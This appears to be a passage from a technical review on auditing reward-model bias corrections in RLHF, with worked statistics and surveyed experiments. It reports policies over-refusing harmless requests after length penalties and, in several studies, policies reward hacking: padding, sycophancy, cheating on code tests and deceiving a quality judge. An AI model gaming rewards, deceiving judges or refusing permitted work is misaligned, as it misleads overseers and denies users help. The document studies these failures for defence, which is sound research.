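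Later work found that shortcuts can also compete when nobody corrects for them. *MiMu* (2025) reports that image classifiers generalised worst when the backgrounds of their training images gave away the answer, and better when watermarks did. When the images contained both shortcuts, performance was in between, which the paper interprets as the watermark reducing reliance on the background. A survey of language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), lists measuring how shortcuts influence one another as a direction for future research.

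Retraining these classifiers lets them learn a new rule, so they can come to rely more on the remaining shortcut. In the worked case, the correction is a subtraction that leaves the reward model's reliance on every other feature unchanged on the audit data, and only the policy's responses shift.

Corrections that retrain the reward model, such as balancing the preference data by length, could cause both problems. In LMSYS's regression of Arena votes, leaving out length more than tripled the coefficient for lists. A reward model that can no longer use length may similarly put more weight on lists. An auditor can detect this shift by comparing the reward model's linear reliance on lists on audit data before and after retraining. The auditor would still need to measure the policy to detect a shift in its responses.

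## Running the before-and-after test

A before-and-after test optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then compares their responses. Most of the steps below come from Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations for anyone proposing a correction. The auditor should write down every choice before generating any responses, because a long list of features with several ways to measure each makes it easy to find a flattering result afterwards.

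### Choosing the features and their measures

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest formatting and hedging as further candidates. The auditor adds any features found by searching existing responses, such as triple spaces or invented quotations. That search shows only that the reward model scores these features highly, so the auditor still has to check whether the optimised policy uses them.

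The list should also say how the auditor will measure each feature. In their own training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence by asking the policy to state a probability with each of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions. They measured sycophancy by challenging the policy's answers and counting how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Other measures could give different results, since a policy may, for example, sound more assertive without stating higher probabilities. In the Reddit analysis described earlier, the two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72.1% of responses.

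Inaccurate labels make changes look smaller than they are. If an AI model labels confident and hedged responses correctly 80% of the time, a rise of 10 points in the share of confident responses will look like a rise of 6.

### Choosing the starting policies

The outcome of a correction can depend on the starting policy, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two policies from different lineages. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model probably pad and hedge in similar ways, so they make a weaker test than models from two developers. One should be the policy the developer plans to train. The auditor should report each policy's results separately, since an average could hide a gain in one and a loss in another.

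If the developer fitted the correction on audit data, the choice of data can also change the outcome. To check this, the auditor fits the correction once on responses that people judged and once on responses that an AI model judged, then runs the test with each version.

### Optimising with and without the correction

For each starting policy, the auditor needs responses from that policy, from a version optimised against the original reward and from a version optimised against the corrected reward. Everything else, including the prompts, sampling settings and any length limit, should stay the same.

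Best-of-N selection is the cheaper way to optimise. It needs no training, and the auditor can score one saved set of drafts with both rewards. But it can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on how far it can move from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence:

log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 3.2 for 64 drafts, and reaching a limit of 10 would take about 60,000. A training run can go further and produce responses that would almost never appear among 64 drafts. Best-of-N can therefore miss a form of exploitation that the policy has to learn step by step.

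*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar difference between the two methods. Accuracy on the benchmark it introduced was a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N selection, but it was not enough to predict reinforcement learning results, which also depended on the training set-up. If the developer will use reinforcement learning, the auditor should therefore include at least a short training run.

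A short run can also miss exploitation that would have begun later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A 100-step run would have missed most of that range.

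An auditor can also plant a bias to find out whether a run is long enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants biases in AI judges. To adapt this idea, an auditor could do a separate run with a small reward bonus for a harmless habit, such as ending with a question. If the policy doesn't pick up the habit within the planned number of steps, the main run is probably too short to reveal other biases of that size.

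The auditor should also record each policy's KL divergence from its starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning tends to need more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve quality and to start damaging it. The amount of exploitation can therefore differ between methods at the same divergence, so the auditor should compare only policies optimized with the same method. The divergence between the original and corrected policies is useful when no feature changes, because a value near zero means the correction hardly affected the policy.

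### Measuring quality with a separate judge

The reward model's scores cannot show whether quality improved, because the policy was just trained to raise them. A second judge can have the same faults as the reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies against one AI judge and evaluates them with a panel of stronger judges not used in training. The training judge and the panel use the same rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, so a gap between their scores reveals mistakes in applying the rubric but not faults in the rubric itself.

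Those faults can be large. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case in which a strong judge supplied the reward and did not become more likely to give undeserved credit on the criteria. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The auditor's judge should therefore use neither the reward model's training data nor its rubric.

Even a separate judge can be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also deceived the judge meant to represent true quality. Questions with known answers avoid most of this problem, but they cover only part of what makes a response good. An auditor can combine them with human ratings of a smaller sample, without telling the raters which policy wrote each response.

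### Correlations that vanish when prompts are pooled

Before optimising anything, auditors often check whether the reward model's corrected score still correlates with response length. The result can depend on whether they pool responses to different prompts.

| Question | Length of draft | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 words | 2.0 |
| Easy | 200 words | 3.0 |
| Hard | 300 words | 1.5 |
| Hard | 400 words | 2.5 |

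Across all four drafts, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero because the difference between the questions offsets the bonus for length. But on each question, the longer draft scores a full point higher, so best-of-N would choose it both times.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the fitted-curve correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. The table shows the average absolute correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval prompts.

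| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts pooled | 0.316 | 0.037 |
| Within each prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 |

The within-prompt figure, which is the one that affects selection, rose slightly after the correction, although the pooled figure suggests that length bias was nearly eliminated. Lamparth and colleagues calculated the within-prompt figure by correlating length with score among the 64 drafts for each prompt and averaging the results over prompts. This average can still hide a bias that is positive for some prompts and negative for others, so the auditor should also calculate it for each type of prompt.

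### Changes in the scale of the scores

A correction that changes the spread of the scores acts like a change in the KL penalty β. Suppose it lowers the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 1.2. With β = 0.1, this acts like keeping the original spread and raising β to 0.125. The policy stays closer to the starting model, so its confidence might fall only because the optimisation was weaker.

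A correction can also widen the spread of rewards. In one example by Lamparth and colleagues, length is negatively correlated with both confidence and quality, so the length bonus partly offsets the rewards for the other two. Removing the bonus raises the reward's standard deviation by about 26%, and the policy then moves further from its starting point.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction. The standard deviation is best calculated within prompts. The auditor can also repeat the test with the corrected scores rescaled to their original spread. A change in confidence that persists after rescaling is not just a result of stronger or weaker optimisation. If the training software already rescales rewards in each batch, the auditor should record the spread during training too.

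Benchmarks based on rankings miss changes in the scale of a reward model's scores, and these changes can matter for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it can produce a worse policy than a less accurate reward model.

Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores. An auditor can make it sensitive to their scale by sampling a draft with probability proportional to exp(score/β) instead of always taking the top one. As the number of drafts grows, this approaches the best policy under the training objective.

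### Setting tolerance bands

Two samples of responses will always differ slightly, so the auditor needs a band within which a difference could be due to chance. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the auditor has 400 independent responses from each policy. The 95% band on the difference in average confidence is

1.96 × 0.2 × √(2/400) = 0.028

in either direction. A yes-or-no feature that appears in half of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its band is ±0.069. To reduce that to ±0.028, the auditor would need 2,500 responses from each policy.

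When testing ten features, the auditor can limit false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among the features. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and widens the band for confidence to ±0.040. Lamparth and colleagues keep the narrower bands to avoid missing a substitution. A reasonable compromise is to use the wider band for the main result and retest any feature whose change falls outside the narrower band but inside the wider one.

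Both policies should answer the same prompts so that the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for these paired comparisons. If the two policies' confidence has a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing narrows the band from ±0.028 to ±0.020. Averaging several responses to each prompt narrows it further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

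However, several responses to the same prompt are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated sampling. Resampling whole prompts, as for the robustness value, gives a suitable band.

A difference inside the band doesn't show that nothing changed. With only 20 responses per policy, the band for confidence would be ±0.124, and nearly any correction would pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by setting in advance the smallest change that matters. For confidence, an auditor might choose 0.05.

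| Responses per policy | Observed change | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.01 | −0.018 to +0.038 | Any change is too small to matter |
| 400 | +0.04 | +0.012 to +0.068 | Confidence rose, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 400 | +0.08 | +0.052 to +0.108 | Confidence rose by enough to matter |
| 20 | +0.01 | −0.114 to +0.134 | Too little data to tell |

### Allowing for variation between training runs

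These bands cover only the variation between responses. Two training runs with the same reward and settings also produce different policies, because the random seed affects details such as the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training run with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

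Suppose average confidence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows the 95% band on the difference between the original and corrected rewards, without pairing.

| Training runs per reward | Responses per run | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±0.062 |
| 1 | 4,000 | ±0.056 |
| 4 | 400 | ±0.031 |
| 16 | 400 | ±0.015 |

Collecting ten times as many responses from a single run barely narrows the band, while adding three more runs halves it. The figures in the table apply when the auditor already knows how much runs vary. An auditor who has to estimate this variation from four runs per reward should use a multiplier of about 2.45 instead of 1.96, which gives ±0.039. An auditor with only one run per reward cannot estimate the variation.

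Lamparth and colleagues trained four runs per setting and calculated their intervals by resampling both runs and responses. Four runs are enough to detect only fairly large effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, calculates from the variation it measured between runs that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds for each of the two set-ups, and a 2-point gain takes about 100. By the same rule, four seeds would detect a gain of about 10 points. The variation between checkpoints of a single run can't replace additional runs, because it doesn't show how much another run would differ.

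Best-of-N doesn't train the policy, so the auditor needs only fresh sets of drafts. If the correction retrains the reward model, the auditor should also repeat that training with several seeds, because its results vary.

The auditor can check the whole procedure by comparing two groups of runs that use the same reward and differ only in their seeds. If the test reports a change much more often than the chosen error rate allows, the bands are too narrow.

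### Testing partial corrections

When quality falls after a correction, the correction may have been too strong, or the feature may have carried real information. Lamparth and colleagues separate these explanations by applying only part of the correction:

corrected score = score − c × g₁ × length

Here g₁ is the original model's linear reliance on length, and c ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction) while β stays fixed. The table shows invented results for two reward models.

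| Share of the correction applied | Accuracy with reward model A | Accuracy with reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 62% | 59% |
| 50% | 63% | 58% |
| 75% | 61% | 57% |
| 100% | 57% | 56% |

For model A, applying half of the correction gives better answers than applying none or all of it, so the full correction is too strong and the developer can weaken it. For model B, every partial correction lowers accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correction removes useful information, which changing the correction's strength cannot restore.

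The second pattern could have other causes. Quality would also fall steadily in the worked case with three features, even though length has no value of its own there. A steady shift towards another spurious feature could produce the same pattern. The auditor should therefore measure every listed feature at each value of c.

Testing five strengths from two starting policies, with four training runs per combination, takes 40 runs. Best-of-N needs much less compute because the auditor can rescore the same drafts at every strength. Keeping the best of several strengths favours lucky results, so the auditor should confirm the chosen strength on new prompts and, if training was involved, with new seeds.

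### Wording the result

Because a clean result covers only the listed features, Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel", not "no substitution". The statement should also give the conditions of the test, since the result may not hold for another policy or a longer training run. For example:

> We trained two starting policies for 600 steps against the original and the corrected reward, with 16 runs for each combination. With both policies, the correction shortened responses and raised accuracy on questions with known answers. Average stated confidence, sycophancy and use of headings changed by less than the limits we set in advance. We did not test other features.

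If a listed feature changed, the statement should name it and give its average level in all three policies. The auditor should also keep all the responses. If someone later suspects a feature that wasn't on the list, such as flattery, the auditor can measure it without retraining the policies.

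## What before-and-after tests have found

Lamparth and colleagues ran a before-and-after test on a length penalty, one of the simplest corrections developers use. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at its strongest it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Tests of other corrections have had mixed results, and few measured any feature besides length.

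### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on UltraFeedback prompts. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang and colleagues had searched for hidden biases. The length penalty subtracted λ points from a response's score for every 100 tokens.

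The experiment included four training runs of 600 steps at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8). For comparison, triple spaces between words raised the same reward model's scores by about 1.2 points on political topics.

The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and how often it is right.

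| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
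| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the unpenalised policy stated higher confidence in the correct one about 72% of the time, compared with 65% at λ = 8.

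The runs without a penalty ended with almost the same confidence and trivia accuracy as the starting policy. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not cause the changes, and the comparison between λ = 0 and λ = 8 isolates the effect of the penalty. Rescaling the stated probabilities would not repair the damage, because it would not correct any wrong answers.

Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8. The fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for the other 0.04, so the summary "the policy traded length for confidence" would leave out most of the change.

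The fall in trivia accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. Each run was tested on 1,000 questions, so sampling error within a run is only about 1.6 percentage points, and most of the interval from 0.29 to 0.52 must come from differences between the four runs. A rough calculation from the published intervals, using the multiplier of 2.45 for four runs per reward, gives a band of roughly ±0.17 around zero. The observed drop of 0.15 lies just inside it. By the same calculation, the changes in length and calibration error lie outside their bands, and the change in confidence lies barely outside. The decline from 0.56 to 0.52 to 0.41 supports a real loss of accuracy, but estimating its size would take more runs.

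Sycophancy showed no reliable change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the starting policy already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left little room for an increase. The intervals extend about six points either way, so the test could also have missed a moderate change.

### Redirected optimisation or lost content

The result with λ = 8 counts as harmful bias substitution under the outcome labels that Lamparth and colleagues define, if trivia accuracy stands for true quality and stated confidence is treated as spurious. The label requires only that confidence changed and quality fell. They also offer a causal explanation, which the label does not require. They argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that the policy learned to exploit confidence once length no longer increased the reward.

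Other experiments also support the link between confidence and reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2025) appended numerical confidence ratings to otherwise identical responses. Lamparth and colleagues report that reward models gave higher scores to the versions with higher ratings. This preference may come from human raters, since other researchers have found that raters penalise expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

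A rival explanation is that shortening answers itself reduces accuracy. Elaborating can help a model reach the right answer, and a model trained to be brief may lose that benefit. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on reasoning models in which length penalties applied throughout training hurt performance. Confidence could then rise as a side effect, because shorter answers leave less room for caveats. The stable MMLU scores fit this explanation as well as theirs, since single-letter answers can't be shortened.

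Both explanations are harder to apply to the trivia test. The policy gave only one best guess and a probability, so it had few words to cut and little hedging to remove. Habits it learned on longer responses must have carried over and lowered its accuracy.

The results also depended on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204, so there was little length exploitation to correct, perhaps partly because training cut off every response at 256 tokens. With λ = 4, length returned to roughly its starting level, and none of the changes in confidence, calibration or trivia accuracy was clearly significant. The clear harm appeared with λ = 8, which made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that overcorrects a length bias than about one that exactly cancels it.

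Overshooting also makes the rise in confidence harder to interpret. A penalty larger than the original length bonus makes the reward for length negative. If longer responses tend to be less confident, the formulas from the worked case with three features then imply that confidence rises above its starting level, even when the reward model does not reward confidence. The increase from 0.81 to 0.84 therefore does not show that the reward model rewarded confidence.

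Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the optimised policy's scores depended more on confidence. They suggest regressing the scores on stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, while controlling for length. Fein and colleagues provide a partial check on the same reward model by labelling answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and recording which label it scored highest. The highest-scoring label had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the model ranked the correct answer first, the highest correlation among the five reward models they tested before any correction. The model's scoring of confidence thus partly tracks what it can judge correctly, so optimising against it would less obviously produce indiscriminate overconfidence. But like the other four, it scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged.

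An auditor could test the rival explanation by instructing the policy trained without a penalty to answer in about 170 tokens. If its answers become as inaccurate and confident as the penalised policy's, brevity is enough to explain the result, but if they stay accurate, the penalised training must have changed something besides length.

Lamparth and colleagues also did not measure whether the penalised policy declined to answer more often. They consider this unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy, partly because the AI judge compared answers with known correct ones. But the judge would mark a refusal as wrong, so more refusals would lower accuracy. The rise in average confidence is better evidence against this explanation, since a policy that often declined to answer would probably not report higher confidence.

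### Two published corrections under best-of-64 selection

The second test covered two corrections, the fitted length curve of Huang and colleagues and the linear probe of Fein and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 drafts per prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had each of five reward models choose the best draft, with and without each correction. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on a separate set of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K mathematics questions.

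As described earlier, the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, but not the correlation within prompts. The table gives the within-prompt correlation for each reward model and the length-controlled win rate of the drafts chosen after the correction against those chosen before it. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | After probe | Win rate with curve | Win rate with probe |
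|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve reversed the length preference of all three Skywork models, which then favoured shorter drafts. It significantly improved the win rate for two reward models, lowered it for two, and barely changed it for the fifth. The probe moved all five correlations towards zero and improved the win rate for four models. DeBERTa, an older model with a strong preference for long responses, gained the most, at 4.4 points. The other three gained less than two points each.

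Both corrections also produced results that an auditor could not have predicted from the correlations. The curve left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest remaining dependence on length in the table, yet improved its win rate more than any other model's. AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost no dependence on length after the probe, but its win rate of 46.2% was the lowest of the ten. Even the within-prompt correlation, which is a better measure than the pooled one, is weak evidence of whether the chosen responses are better.

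On GSM8K, where correct answers are known, most results hardly changed.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | With curve | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Average | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

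The probe's average gain comes almost entirely from DeBERTa, and most of the curve's average loss comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B. No result for the three Skywork models changed by more than 0.6 points, so the probe's three small gains for these models on AlpacaEval have no clear counterpart on questions with known answers.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the curve because Lamparth and colleagues used its standard strength for every reward model, although Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked better on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues also found that using corrected scores to prepare preference data for training policies raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 9.5 points over policies trained with uncorrected scores. The best-of-64 test shows that the curve can fail for some reward models, but not that it usually fails.

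Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer co-wrote both the paper that introduced the probe and the paper that compared it with the curve. Both papers report the same average results for the probe under best-of-64 selection, so they should count as one piece of evidence. A test by researchers who developed neither correction would be stronger evidence.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. A difference of one or two points in win rate could therefore reflect the length of the chosen drafts instead of their quality.

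Neither correction was tested for bias substitution here, because nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or any other spurious feature in the chosen drafts. The win rates alone cannot distinguish overcorrection from harmful substitution, or show whether a success was contaminated by another bias.

### What 30 published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training and found that none provided the evidence their framework requires to certify that a correction succeeded.

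| What is known about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not track a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
| No measurement isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

The corrections may still have worked, even though this evidence is missing. Most of the surveyed work predates the 2026 framework that requires measuring both quality and a list of other features, so earlier researchers had no particular reason to measure both. The survey also includes many successful tests. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reported higher length-controlled win rates and shorter responses in all seven of its settings. In a 2023 study that assigned length to a small separate model and then discarded that model, human judges preferred the corrected policy to the uncorrected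 one 57% of the time.

The five failures vary, and some of the same works also report successes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. On one of them, Stack, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy beat the uncorrected one in 57% of simulated comparisons. On another, RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy won just 44% of comparisons. Overcorrecting for length probably doesn't explain that loss, because the correction had so little effect on the correlation.

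*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and colleagues, 2024) added a length penalty to a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In one summarisation setting, the win rate against reference summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation includes the variation between runs. Two more failures come from the best-of-64 test, where the curve and the probe each lowered quality for some reward models. The fifth failure is the data-balancing result from Bu and colleagues.

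Researchers have also reached different conclusions about the same correction. *ODIN* reported that its correction produced better policies than an uncorrected reward model when responses of equal length were compared. Bu and colleagues saw no advantage, but they compared policies after the same number of training steps, when their response lengths differed. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the policy trained with the correction had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, against 19.0% without it. But the starting policy had scored 17.0% before training, so the corrected run may have failed to train properly.

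Only three of the twelve works that reported higher quality also tracked a feature such as length or refusal in the optimised policy. One of them, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026), trained a reward model on examples designed to separate causes of quality from irrelevant features. Under best-of-N selection, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every number of drafts tested. A developer who measured only quality would have missed this small increase. None of the 30 works measured the optimised policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

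### Evidence that other features move with length

The evidence is mixed on whether sycophantic responses are longer or shorter. In the Reddit data described earlier, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour tended to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in six of the eight models when they compared simple averages. They also cite an experiment in which training models to sound warmer increased sycophancy and shortened responses from 877 to 734 characters. Both findings suggest that a preference for short responses could favour sycophantic ones.

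These associations do not show what a penalty would do. Warmth training may affect length and sycophancy separately, and the Reddit responses come from existing models. The GRPO experiment did apply a penalty, but it measured whether the policy abandoned correct answers when challenged, so it did not test the relationship in the Reddit data, which involves endorsing a user's conduct.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the opposite relationship in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained each policy, based on Llama-2-7B, to exploit a reward model by either agreeing with users, padding responses or cheating on programming tests. They then measured how often each kind of exploitation occurred, without training the policies further.

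| Exploit used in training | Sycophancy | Length exploitation | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Code tests | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

Learning to exploit sycophancy raised length exploitation by 27 points, but the reverse effect was less than six points. Learning to cheat on code tests raised sycophancy much more than learning to exploit length did. This is surprising because Beigi and colleagues also plotted the reward model's internal activations, and sycophancy and length exploits occupied "nearly identical regions", with code cheating further away. The plot uses t-SNE, which does not preserve distances reliably, so the overlap is weak evidence that one exploit leads to the other. The measured increases are more informative, though they come from one base model and three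 seeds.

The clearest result against bias substitution came from a defence that reduces the whole reward when a detector, trained on the reward model's activations, flags a response as exploitative. Training the defence on either length or sycophancy alone also reduced exploitation of the other. The version trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% achieved by training on sycophancy. The version trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178.

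This result may differ from that of the GRPO experiment because the two corrections work differently. A length penalty reduces the reward for each added token and leaves every other source of reward in place. The detector withholds reward from a response that resembles known exploits, even if the resemblance comes from a different feature. The two experiments also measured different features, since Beigi and colleagues did not report stated confidence. Their result shows that a correction aimed at one feature need not increase exploitation of others, but it does not show that a length penalty is safe.

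A length penalty may also push a policy towards refusals, because they are usually short. Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tested a length penalty on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model from the one in the GRPO experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policies' win rate still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare the refusal rate with that of unpenalised policies, so the penalty may have caused the refusals or only failed to prevent them.

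*Patterning in Practice* (2026) found a related shift in reward models. The researchers reweighted preference pairs to remove biases that a benchmark had revealed. This reduced the weight of pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful response to a short refusal. Accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by about 44 points as the reward model began to favour refusing harmless requests. An optimised policy might exploit this preference, but the study did not train one.

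### How general the effect is

The GRPO experiment gives direct evidence that a strong length penalty can make a policy more confident and worse calibrated, and somewhat weaker evidence that it lowers accuracy. The experiment used one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Much larger models may hedge for different reasons or keep their accuracy when they write less, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

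The other tests add evidence that corrections can go wrong, but most do not show which other features the optimisation favoured afterwards. The best-of-64 test covers five reward models but does not measure other spurious features. The survey covers many training methods and datasets but includes few such measurements. Miao and colleagues add three language models and describe a different feature, but they do not make the comparison needed to attribute it to the penalty. The probe and the detector were used successfully, so it is unlikely that every correction causes harm.

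The tests therefore don't support a general rate at which corrections lead to bias substitution, but an auditor can use them to decide what to measure. They give reason to measure confidence and refusals after a length penalty, and to use more than one measure of sycophancy, because existing results conflict on whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

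## Correcting several features at once

If a policy can shift from exploiting a corrected feature to exploiting an uncorrected one, the obvious remedy is to correct more features. Some methods start from a list of features the developer wants to remove. Others instead assume that spurious features differ from quality in a particular way, so a hidden feature that breaks the assumption can stay in the reward.

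### Subtracting a whole list

Joint projection extends the standard correction for length. The developer fits a linear formula to the scores on the audit data, as before, but subtracts every listed spurious term:

corrected score = score − g₁ × length − g₂ × confidence − …

To show the effect, suppose the reward model in the earlier worked case also rewards a fourth feature, flattery, with the same weight as the others. Suppose also that flattery in the starting policy's drafts has a correlation of −0.3 with length, −0.2 with confidence and zero with quality. The table gives each feature's average after optimisation.

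| Terms removed | Length | Confidence | Flattery | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Length | −0.125 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Length and confidence | 0 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Length, confidence and flattery | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding confidence to the correction stops the policy from becoming more confident, but flattery rises further because the rewards for length and confidence had both been limiting it. Correcting more features leaves fewer to exploit, but the policy can exploit the remaining ones more. As with a correction for one feature, checks on audit data would not reveal this, so Lamparth and colleagues conclude that correcting several features cannot solve the problem unless developers also test the optimised policy.

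The longer corrections also fail to recover the quality lost when the length bonus was removed. They can remove more quality if the developer has no measure of it to include, because the regression then attributes to the listed features whatever part of quality they predict. Suppose a reward model scores quality alone, and ten style features, uncorrelated with one another, each have a correlation of 0.2 with quality. Each feature predicts 4% of the variance in quality, so together they predict 40%. By the formulas of the worked case, after subtracting all ten, the reward would raise average quality only 60% as much at the same β. Including verified correctness in the regression, and leaving its term in the score, would protect only the part of quality that correctness captures.

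### Penalising differences between groups

An invariance penalty acts while the reward model is training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into groups by a named feature, such as ranges of length, and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions. They want a reward that would stay the same if only the named feature changed. Equal distributions are necessary for this but not sufficient, because a reward model could favour long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, and still give long and short answers the same distribution overall.

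The penalty also removes real differences in quality if one group is better on average. A conditional version compares winning responses only with each other, and does the same for losing responses, so one group can still win more often than another.

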